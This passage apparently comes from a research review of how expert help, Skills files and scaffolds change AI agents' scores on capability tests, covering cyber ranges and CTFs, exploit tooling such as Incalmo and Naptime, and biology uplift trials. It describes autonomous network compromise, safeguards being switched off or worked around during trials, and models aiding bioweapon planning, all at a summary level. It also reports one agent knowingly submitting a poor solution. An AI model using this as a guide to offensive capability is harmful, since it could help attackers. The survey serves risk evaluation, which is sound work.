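| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with self-written Skills than with no Skills. The researchers examined a small number of runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never read the Skill. That explains why the Skills didn't help, but not why scores fell, since an unread file should make little difference. In Claude Code, where the agent wrote the Skill and did the task in the same run, writing the Skill sometimes used up effort that the task needed.

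Some self-written Skills also contained mistakes stated as fact. One stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres, so the second agent applied a conversion and gave a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-written Skill warned against that assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so this example is not clear-cut.

The penalty for self-written guidance seems to depend on the set-up. According to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), the first version of *SkillsBench* (February 2026) found a loss of only 1.3 points from self-written Skills and a gain of 16.2 points from human-written ones, almost the same gain as in the later version. In finance, Bek and colleagues found practically no effect, a rise of 0.005 on their scale, even though the agents used far more tokens. Across these experiments, models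 gain little or nothing from writing their own guidance before trying the task. The evidence that doing so seriously harms their performance is much weaker.

### Skills refined through trial and error

The results change when the system can revise a Skill after testing it. In *Skill∞* (2026), Tao, Wu and colleagues start with a template with no advice about the task. An agent runs the task, studies the record of its failures and proposes a revised Skill, which a separate reviewer accepts or rejects. The system can test up to four versions of each Skill. It also improves its procedure for revising Skills in the same way before applying it to the benchmark.

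The test covered 83 *SkillsBench* tasks and used GPT-6 Luna, a newer model than those in the original experiment. The model's pass rate was 60.7% with refined Skills, 56.4% with human-written Skills, 45.5% with no Skills, and 42.9% with Skills it wrote for itself without refinement. Results differed widely between fields.

| Field | Tasks | No Skills | Human-written | Refined automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
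| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Office work | 14 | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 11 | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Software engineering | 14 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Media and content production | 9 | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |

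Automatic refinement easily beat the human-written text in mathematics, media and software, but it added nothing in cybersecurity and produced less than half the gain that the human text did in natural science. The counts are small, and in cybersecurity, with seven tasks and five trials of each, the human text's advantage was six runs out of 35. Still, cybersecurity and natural science, the two fields closest to dangerous capabilities, are among those where the human text did better.

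Two other systems provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tests its Skills before keeping them and stores notes on how each one performed. On the tasks that its own Skills successfully covered, the agent scored 85.24%, against 81.17% with human Skills. On all 75 tasks, including those where it failed to produce a useful Skill, it scored 46.95% without Skills, 53.42% with its own and 59.67% with human ones, so its own Skills raised its score about half as much as human Skills did.

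In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) used a strong model as the expert. Claude Opus 5.5 worked through sets of business tasks, and a product from their company, Zep, turned the model's confirmed successes into Skills. Three weaker models then did the same tasks, and their pass rates were 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points higher with the Skills than without them. Most of the gain came on tasks the stronger model had already solved. The experiment did not compare these Skills with human-written ones, and it shows little about performance on new tasks. The approach is also less useful for testing the most capable model available, which has no stronger model to learn from.

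Together, these results suggest that good guidance doesn't have to come from a human specialist. Expertise is still needed, though, because the refinement in *Skill∞* depends on an automatic test of success for each *SkillsBench* task. Somebody who understood the task wrote that test, which meant defining a correct result instead of explaining how to reach one. Much laboratory work has no quick and reliable test, so this kind of refinement would have no feedback to use there.

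The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the humans, because their Skills stayed as written while the automatic ones went through rounds of testing on the kind of task the benchmark would score. The PUFF engineers gave their specialist a similar chance to correct the rules, and this exposed many gaps in them.

If a program can check whether a task was done correctly, a threat actor who lacks expertise might make up for some of it with computing time. A threat actor's lack of expertise is therefore not always a good reason to evaluate a model's capabilities without guidance.

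### When written guidance fails

In *SkillsBench*, tasks with the most Skills or the longest ones gained least. Tasks with one to three Skills gained 18 to 19 points, but those with four or more gained 10.1. Skills of compact or standard length brought gains of about 19 to 21 points, while the longest, most comprehensive ones brought 0.7. However, these figures compare different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest Skills, which may have been harder tasks to help with. A fairer test would give agents a short and a long version of the same advice.

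On 13 of the 87 tasks, Skills lowered the pass rate. The researchers looked at examples and found three recurring causes:

- The Skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.
- The Skill replaced a better approach that the agent would have taken by default.
- The Skill sent the agent to a tool that it could not repair when something went wrong.

The explanations are plausible, but chance could have produced some of these losses. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, was a difference of only four runs.

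Losses are more prominent in software work, where models already have extensive knowledge. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) concludes that a Skill's value depends on what the agent would have done without it. Skills helped when they supplied a concrete step that the agent tended to omit, and hurt performance when the agent followed a ready-made template over the task's instructions. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) summarizes that benchmark's results as limited gains, with some losses where the Skill conflicted with the surrounding project.

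*SkillsBench* could not rule out that adding any text at all changes an agent's behaviour. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) controlled for this in web development by also testing a text of exactly the same length as the Skill. On average, the Skills made performance worse, with losses on easy tasks and useful gains on a small minority of others. The added length caused the harm for some models, and the content caused it for others. The gains in *SkillsBench* may therefore not apply everywhere, although public web-development Skills may contain little that a current model doesn't know.

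An agent also has to find the right Skill and use it well. In *SkillsBench*, agents usually had little trouble finding the Skill, but they often failed after opening it, and half of all runs with Skills failed. Those agents had only a few Skills to choose from, which a person had matched to the task. When *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made agents search a large collection, their pass rates on the same benchmark fell. Searching could still help where nobody had prepared Skills for the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark of command-line tasks, finding and adapting existing Skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5%.

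*SkillBuffBench* is designed to measure how much of the benefit remains after this search, but it has not yet reported results. Specialists in biology and materials science contributed its research tasks, along with their own Skills. It describes hand-picked Skills as an upper bound on what Skills can contribute. That is reasonable for a particular Skill, but not for expert help in general, because a better-prepared text might help more.

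Some human-written Skills seem to leave considerable room for improvement. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) had to revise several from *SkillsBench* before using them in its own tests. Some explained things the agents could already do and left out the step they struggled with. Others had such poor descriptions that agents rarely opened them. Experts can't easily tell which advice an agent needs without watching it work.

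### Scaffolds without specialist knowledge

The gains from Skills are easier to interpret alongside comparisons of scaffolds that contain no expertise. In Starace's GAIA experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 scored similarly on the harder questions with either of the two more structured scaffolds. Most of the 28-point gap was between these two and the simplest scaffold, and much of it could be due to the simplest scaffold's different tools.

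More structure could also lower the score. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered only 22.6% of the easier questions correctly with the scaffold that wrote a full plan before acting, about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. With the same planning scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions, the best result of any model and scaffold pairing and the cheapest per correct answer. Starace predicted that planning would help most on tasks that involved reading files, but the results did not support this.

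A scaffold can also lower scores by losing information. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which studied tests of safe behaviour rather than capability, found that one scaffold lowered the average score by 7.3 points. That scaffold divided each question among several copies of the model and usually dropped the answer options in the process. Two other scaffolds changed the average by less than a point. Some individual models' scores changed much more than the average. On a test of whether models flatter the user, the scaffold that divided up the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

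METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for commercial coding harnesses over an evaluator's own software, even though the harnesses' developers have put a lot of work into them and optimised them for their own models. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop of acting and observing. For GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, a METR scaffold that proposes several actions and carries out the one it rates highest. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

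The failures resembled some of those with Skills. In one run with Claude Code, Opus made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A shortage of tokens probably did not cause the failures, since quadrupling the token budget barely changed Claude Code's preliminary result.

METR suggests that the commercial harnesses gained little because their developers built them for work in which a person checks in regularly, while METR's tests run unattended. It also thinks that small adjustments, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, might have improved their scores moderately. METR expects the difference to be modest for other recent models too. That expectation needs checking for each new model, because METR compared only two models and Starace's comparison of five found a range from 6 to 28 points.

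## Cyber evaluations with and without expert help

Researchers have made similar comparisons on tests of whether a model can break into computer systems. Most of these tests take one of two forms. In the first, the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the model has to find a weakness in a program, file or website and use it to recover a secret string of text called the "flag". The format comes from competitions for people, and challenges range from secondary school to professional level. A typical challenge tests one skill. Scoring is simple because the submitted string is either right or wrong.

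A cyber range is a simulated computer network. The model has to chain many steps to reach a goal, such as copying data from a protected database, so a range is closer to a real intrusion. For example, AISI's range The Last Ones represents a company network and has 32 steps. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Evaluators can also measure partial progress on a range by counting the steps a model completes or the valuable assets it reaches.

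### Hints written for each puzzle

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collected 40 challenges from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions. It measured each challenge's difficulty by the time the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Eight models attempted every challenge in two modes. In unguided mode, the agent received only the goal and the starting files. In guided mode, it answered a series of questions, written by people who knew the solution, that led towards the flag.

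The questions revealed a lot about the solutions. In one challenge, GPT-4o got the second of five questions wrong but still recovered the flag, and the third question contained the answer to the second. Each hint was written for a single puzzle, unlike a Skill, which covers a whole class of tasks, so one might expect the hints to raise scores sharply.

| Model | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% |
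| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Guidance raised the scores of four models, lowered those of three and left one unchanged. The average went from 9.7% to 10.9%, a difference of half a challenge out of 40. Each model had a single attempt, so luck could explain most of the individual changes. The limits also differed, because an unguided agent could take 15 turns in total, while a guided one had 5 turns and one answer for each question.

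A second experiment gave the two strongest models three attempts in each of four scaffolds. Guidance helped in six of the eight pairings of model and scaffold and never hurt, and the average rose from 15.9% to 20%. No agent without guidance solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet with guidance solved one that had taken just over two hours.

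On the hardest challenge, the hints named the right technique, but no model could carry it out.

Cybench can no longer measure much of the effect of expert help on the best models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of a 37-challenge subset with ten attempts at each, so help of any kind could add at most 23.5 percentage points. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, says his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated".

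### Specialist tools and repeated attempts

Project Naptime began with an objection to the test conditions in Meta's 2024 benchmark, CyberSecEval 2. In that benchmark, a model was given the source code of a small program and had to find an input that would make the program fail in a particular way. It had to reply with the answer alone, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Models scored low, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

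Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought these conditions were unrealistically difficult. They let the models reason at length, gave them specialist tools that mimic how a human researcher works, and checked every attempt automatically. The best score rose from 5% to 100% on tests involving a memory flaw called a buffer overflow, and from 24% to 76% on a second set called "advanced memory corruption".

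Their detailed results make it possible to separate the tools from the extra attempts. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Tests | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, with an easy shortcut removed | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

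On the buffer overflow tests, the model scored far higher in one attempt with tools than in 20 without them. On the advanced tests, the tools added only 4 points to a single attempt but 34 points when the model had 20. Part of that gain came from an unintended easy solution to many of the problems. Once Glazunov and Brand removed it, the tools added 23 points. The starting score also depended on the tester. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% with Meta's original set-up and 32% after the researchers improved crash detection, although this change gave the model no help.

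Naptime's gain came partly from expert help and partly from lifting restrictions that no human researcher would face. The expertise lay mostly in choosing the tools and arranging the work, since a debugger or a programming environment contains little knowledge of security.

Weaker models benefited much less from the tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tests, scored 19% without the tools and 21% with them. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% with the tools, partly because it misinterpreted the task. When the researchers added one sentence plainly stating the task, its score rose to 72%.

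Glazunov and Brand cautioned that isolated puzzles are very different from real security research, where much of the work is finding the right place to look. But the project's successor, Big Sleep, soon used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unreported flaw in the database program SQLite, in time for the developers to fix it before release (Willison, 2024).

### Large gains without a security expert

Other teams raised cyber scores with little or no specialist knowledge. For example, earlier studies using various models and scaffolds had reported success rates of 29%, 40% and 72% on InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 challenges from a competition for secondary-school students. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reached 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* using well-known techniques, such as a planning step, more turns and several attempts.

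Those percentages mix different models, so GPT-4o's results alone are a better guide. With the benchmark's original scaffold, it solved 26 of 85 challenges in one attempt and 43 in ten. With the improved scaffold, it solved 79 in five attempts. The team had also installed extra software, including a tool that competitors commonly use, but their best agent solved almost as many challenges without the extra software (78 instead of 81).

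The 95% figure leaves out 15 challenges that the team judged unsolvable or unsuitable. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data. When the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without working through the challenges, it got nine right, although it submitted seven of those so quickly that the team thought those challenges were simply easy. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, but that most of the improvement was genuine.

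*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton-led study, deliberately excluded expert help. It tested how far an adversary could improve an agent with a small amount of computing power, no outside knowledge and no stronger model to learn from. On 36 InterCode-CTF challenges, less than $36 of computing raised the agent's success rate by more than 40% relative to its starting rate of 58%, to above 81%. This is a normalised gain of at least 55%.

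Wei and colleagues left out expert knowledge because it would make it unclear whether the model or the outside source had created the risk. They also point out that less sophisticated adversaries can make this kind of improvement, since it needs no expertise. It works best when an attacker can start again from the same position after each failure. A live system that locks an account after several wrong passwords allows far fewer restarts, so a small budget helps the attacker less.

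In all these studies, one team decided how much effort to put into the agent. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, opened the work to outsiders. Their organisation, Palisade Research, ran AI tracks at two competitions in March 2025, with a prize pool of $7,500. The first competition had 20 challenges and 403 registered teams, most of them human.

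Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The developers of one, CAI, had spent about 500 hours on its custom scaffold. An individual competitor had spent 17 hours on another, including time writing prompts that recommended particular tools. A third was Anthropic's ordinary Claude Code with a prompt for this type of competition, and it finished one place behind CAI. Hundreds of hours of specialised development made almost no difference to the results, though the challenges were too easy to separate the best agents.

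In the second competition, which had 62 harder challenges, CAI solved 20 and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5. Palisade explains that it had not designed its software to work with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. But the agent could still have attempted around 20 challenges, so this limitation may not explain the whole difference.

Petrov and Volkov conclude that prizes are a cheap way to find abilities that a single team would miss. However, they invited nine companies that build AI for offensive security work, and all nine declined or did not reply. Another such company, the developer of CAI, volunteered. If the most skilled developers stay away, a competition can still underestimate what a well-equipped actor could do.

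### The Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic network study

The difference between expert advice and expert-designed software was much larger in tests on simulated networks. For *Incalmo*, a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 computers. They based some on public accounts of real attacks, including the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, and generated the layouts of 30 by algorithm. A system succeeded on a network if it obtained at least one critical asset in any of five attempts, each lasting up to 75 minutes.

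The researchers first tried several existing systems on ten of the networks. The best one gave Claude Sonnet 4 a command line and a prompt that the researchers had written with a security expert at a leading AI company. They then ran it on all 40 networks and compared it with their own system, Incalmo, using the same model. With Incalmo, the model decides which broad task to do next, and software designed by specialists carries it out.

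| Result across 40 networks | Expert-written prompt | Expert-designed task software |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained at least one critical asset | 3 | 37 |
| Succeeded in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Obtained at least half the critical assets | 0 | 21 |
| Obtained every critical asset | 0 | 9 |

The difference between 3 and 37 networks is 85 percentage points, or a normalised gain of 92%. Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 each.

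Both systems contained expert help, one in its prompt and the other in its software, so the 3-network result is not a baseline for an unaided model. Singer and colleagues also found that the prompted models correctly completed only 1% to 30% of the tasks in a set of reference solutions, depending on the model. The models did irrelevant work, made mistakes in execution and lost track as the record of their work grew. Expert instructions, like the surgeons', tend to include little detail about execution, which Incalmo's software handles instead.

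### Whether 37 out of 40 is a score for the model

Several results suggest that the software accounted for most of the models' success. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo with ten models on the ten networks, and every model succeeded on between six and nine. Together, small models using Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten, while larger models using the expert's prompt succeeded on two. In the Equifax simulation, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 used Incalmo to extract data from every database, while the stronger Sonnet 4 extracted a single file using the expert's prompt.

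Removing parts of the system had even clearer effects. When the researchers removed the broad tasks and left a menu of smaller ready-made actions, all ten models failed on all ten networks. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks tried when it had to carry out every task itself. When it carried out only one type of task and the software did the rest, it could succeed on all three, depending on the type.

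The model still contributed something, because it had to choose a sensible next task in an unfamiliar network, and some models chose better than others. Caldera, an established attack simulator that has more than 1,000 actions and uses no language model, made little progress on the same ten networks. But Caldera lacks both Incalmo's task software and its language model, so we can't tell from its poor results which of the two was essential. A cleaner test would keep Incalmo's software and replace the model with a simple fixed rule for choosing tasks. Singer and colleagues varied the model and removed parts of the software, but they always used a language model to choose tasks, so the model's share of the result remains unknown.

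It is also unclear how well the software would transfer to other networks. In an earlier version, models fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four more. Anthropic acknowledged in its summary of that version that the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new tools. The 30 generated layouts in the later version reduce this concern, but the same team chose the networks' weaknesses and designed the software to exploit them. All the weaknesses were of publicly known types, and nobody was defending the networks.

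The score of 37 out of 40 is best read as a result for the model and software together. It applies to an attacker who has such software, while 3 out of 40 is a closer estimate for one who has only a model and good advice. Singer and colleagues published their code so that defenders could test their own networks, and using a public tool takes less expertise than building one. A developer who wants to know how much risk its model adds also needs the success rate of the same attacker using the same software without the model.

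### Scores by type of help

The next table shows the main comparisons on one scale. The rows use different tests and models, so they are not a ranking of the types of help.

| Study | Compared conditions | Lower score | Higher score | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, eight models | No hints; expert-written questions | 9.7% | 10.9% | 1% |
| Glazunov and Brand, GPT-4 Turbo on the corrected tests | Original prompt; specialist tools (20 attempts each) | 32% | 55% | 34% |
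| Wei and colleagues | Basic agent; small computing budget | 58% | over 81% | over 55% |
| Turtayev and colleagues, GPT-4o | Original scaffold, 10 attempts; better scaffold, 5 attempts | 51% | 93% | 86% |
| Singer and colleagues, Sonnet 4 | Expert's prompt; expert's task software | 7.5% | 92.5% | 92% |

Expert text has the weakest result here, but it may be more useful to models that are good enough to act on it, such as the much newer ones that *SkillsBench* tested on cybersecurity tasks.

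The studies also differ on whether help favours strong or weak models. Naptime's tools did little for weaker models, which struggled to operate them, while Incalmo lifted small models almost to the level of large ones. This is probably because Incalmo left less work to the model. A model using Naptime's debugger had to know what to look for, whereas one using Incalmo had to do little more than choose a task. Evaluators therefore can't assume that weak models will stay weak with expert help.

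### What newer models do with standard tools

Anthropic soon stopped using Incalmo in its own tests because, it said, the models had become more capable. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025, reports tests on the Carnegie Mellon networks in which the models had only a command line and a standard collection of security tools. At least one Claude model obtained a critical asset on four networks, and no model did so on five others. Sonnet 4.5 consistently outperformed Sonnet 4 and succeeded on a type of network on which every earlier model had failed.

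*AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a later Anthropic post reporting that Sonnet 4.5 could extract all the personal data in the Equifax simulation without the custom toolkit. According to the post, the model succeeded without the toolkit on a minority of the networks.

Anthropic drew two conclusions from the system card results. The first was that specialised software becomes less necessary as models improve, which the Equifax result supports. The second was that failure on the five remaining networks revealed a "critical gap" in the model's abilities, which significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. This second conclusion is much weaker, because older models using Incalmo had achieved at least partial success on nine of ten networks in the same project. If the five networks were among those ten,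 weaker models with expert-designed software had already at least partly succeeded on four or more of them. Sonnet 4.5's failures with standard tools are therefore poor evidence of what an attacker with better tools could do.

Later models got much further on AISI's ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, The Last Ones and a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower. Scores rose steadily each time the computing budget was multiplied, without levelling off. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

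In AISI's next round of results, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, which shows how imprecise a result from ten attempts is.

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run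 took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Some conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, these models did unaided what Sonnet 4, about 18 months earlier, could rarely do with an expert's prompt on the weaker Carnegie Mellon networks.

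### Has the effect of expert help shrunk?

The benefit of expert help has to shrink on older tests, because a model that already solves nearly everything leaves few failures for an expert to remove. In the Equifax simulation, for example, models from early 2025 obtained a single file without Incalmo and succeeded completely with it. Sonnet 4.5 later succeeded completely without it. In this case, the results with expert software gave early warning of what a later model would do with standard tools.

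It is less certain whether expert help still matters at the limit of current ability. AISI's range results compare different models, not the same model with and without a specialist's contribution, and Anthropic's 2025 results don't include an Incalmo run for Sonnet 4.5. In the recent *Skill∞* experiment, human-written Skills helped GPT-6 Luna on cybersecurity tasks almost as much as they had helped older models in *SkillsBench*. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that written expertise has stopped helping newer models.

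*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, disagrees with Anthropic. It argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that evaluations should cover the whole system of model, scaffold, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this area, and it also reports that one leading model can now carry out a complete attack on a real network by itself. Both positions could be right in different cases. Expert software may add little for the strongest model on a weakly defended network, but it could still help a cheaper model, or one that anybody can download, succeed where it would otherwise fail, as it did for Haiku 3.5.

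GPT-5.6 Sol would be a good model to test with expert-designed software. It scored zero on Zero Energy while two stronger models succeeded every time, so the test would show whether a specialist can make up for the difference between models. If so, the zero would seriously underestimate what a skilled actor could do with the model.

Expert help may also matter more on defended networks, where an attacker who triggers an alarm may not get another attempt. Repeated attempts, one of the main substitutes for expertise, would be less useful there. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that CTFs may be close to saturation and calls for evaluations with active defenders. AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the most capable models apart, and that it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time response.

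## Trials of AI help on written and computer-based biology tasks

Most cyber tests measure what an agent can do alone. A biological attack would still need people to do much of the work, so evaluators in biology also run uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. The results depend on the participants as well as the model. In the trials below, participants answered questions or wrote plans or code, and nobody handled biological material.

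### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit participants and assign them, usually at random, to a group that is allowed to use AI or a control group that is not. Random assignment makes it less likely that one group starts out more skilled or motivated than the other. Both groups attempt the same tasks. The control group can normally use the internet, because the aim is to measure what AI adds to the resources people already have. Graders score the answers against a key or an expert's list of criteria, and some trials also record the time taken and how confident participants felt.

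Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. The 16 trials they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Six of the trials concerned biology.

The interviewees had trouble with the most basic parts of trial design. Nobody can recruit real attackers, so researchers use students, professionals or specialists, whose motives are different. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these evaluations, adds that practical constraints may lead organisations to use their own employees or only people with a security clearance. Keeping a control group away from AI is also getting harder, because search engines now show AI-written answers and participants can easily open a chatbot against the rules. Participants know whether they are using AI,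 which may affect how hard they try, although graders can be kept from knowing. The developer may also update the model during the trial.

Users also differ in their skill with AI. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might gain little from a model, then succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use such tools. Another complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI now and how well they would perform after a few years of practice. A trial measures users at their current skill, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also has to consider what they could do with practice. Expert-written guidance could help beginners reach that level sooner, since they could follow it without years of practice.

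### The first trials and why they settled little

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early exercise, in 2023, in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how somebody might plan a biological attack. The researchers who ran the exercise concluded that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they had no control group and had not checked what the students could have found with a search engine.

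In a RAND study published in January 2024, 15 teams of three people planned hypothetical attacks, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with only the internet, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Access to a chatbot made no statistically significant difference to the plans' scores, and graders judged that no plan was likely to succeed.

Partway through, the RAND researchers noticed that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, so they added a team with extensive experience using language models. Its average score was almost double that of the comparable teams. RAND concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a model. Because this was only one team, which joined late and was also good at reading academic papers, it's unclear how much its skill with AI contributed to its score. Still, the result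 suggests that a trial with inexperienced users could miss much of the help a model can give.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. OpenAI trained participants to get good results from the model. Each person had up to five hours for five written research tasks. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had involved GPT-4.

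With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness, which was meant to capture the unwritten details a task requires, rose by 0.82 for the experts and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant. OpenAI gave only the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain is not good evidence that expertise helps people use AI. Neither group's version could browse the web or analyse data.

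Walsh reports that critics objected to a statistical correction in OpenAI's analysis, without which the results would have been significant. Researchers still disagree about how much weight to put on significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, and that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for them because nobody currently uses the results for a simple yes-or-no decision. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, rather than the customary 0.05, together with estimates of effect size. The argument for description is strongest in small trials, which can rarely reach significance. But the claim that nobody uses the results for such decisions looks doubtful, since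 Anthropic has used uplift trials in deciding which safeguards a model needs.

Anthropic compared novices who planned with and without its models. Peppin and colleagues note that the company reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 in 2024 without giving the number of participants. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that later trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. That result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for samples as small as 8 to 10 people. With two groups of five, one person scoring 100% instead of 50% raises their group's average by 10 points.

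In their 2024 review, Peppin and colleagues judged the whole field immature. They found that the available evidence did not support popular fears about the models of the time, and noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in all three studies that included an internet comparison. The evidence was also a poor basis for reassurance, since OpenAI acknowledged that even 100 participants were too few to detect anything but very large effects.

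Models have improved a great deal since then, and some of the judgements have changed too. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Trials have also become longer and now let participants combine several models.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

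The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran the most detailed trial of this kind. They tested two groups of novices, meaning people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the longer coding and design tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI.

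| Task set | Type of task | Longest time allowed | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | Design exercise in several parts | 13 hours | 1 |
| ABC-Bench | Coding | 5 hours | 3 |
| World Class Biology | Short answers on research problems | 6 hours | 20 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Choosing all the correct statements | 1.5 hours | 60 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Choosing all the correct statements | 1.5 hours | 40 |
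| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Choosing all the correct statements | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| LAB-Bench | Multiple choice | 1.5 hours | 28 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Short answers on hard academic questions | 4 hours | 18 |

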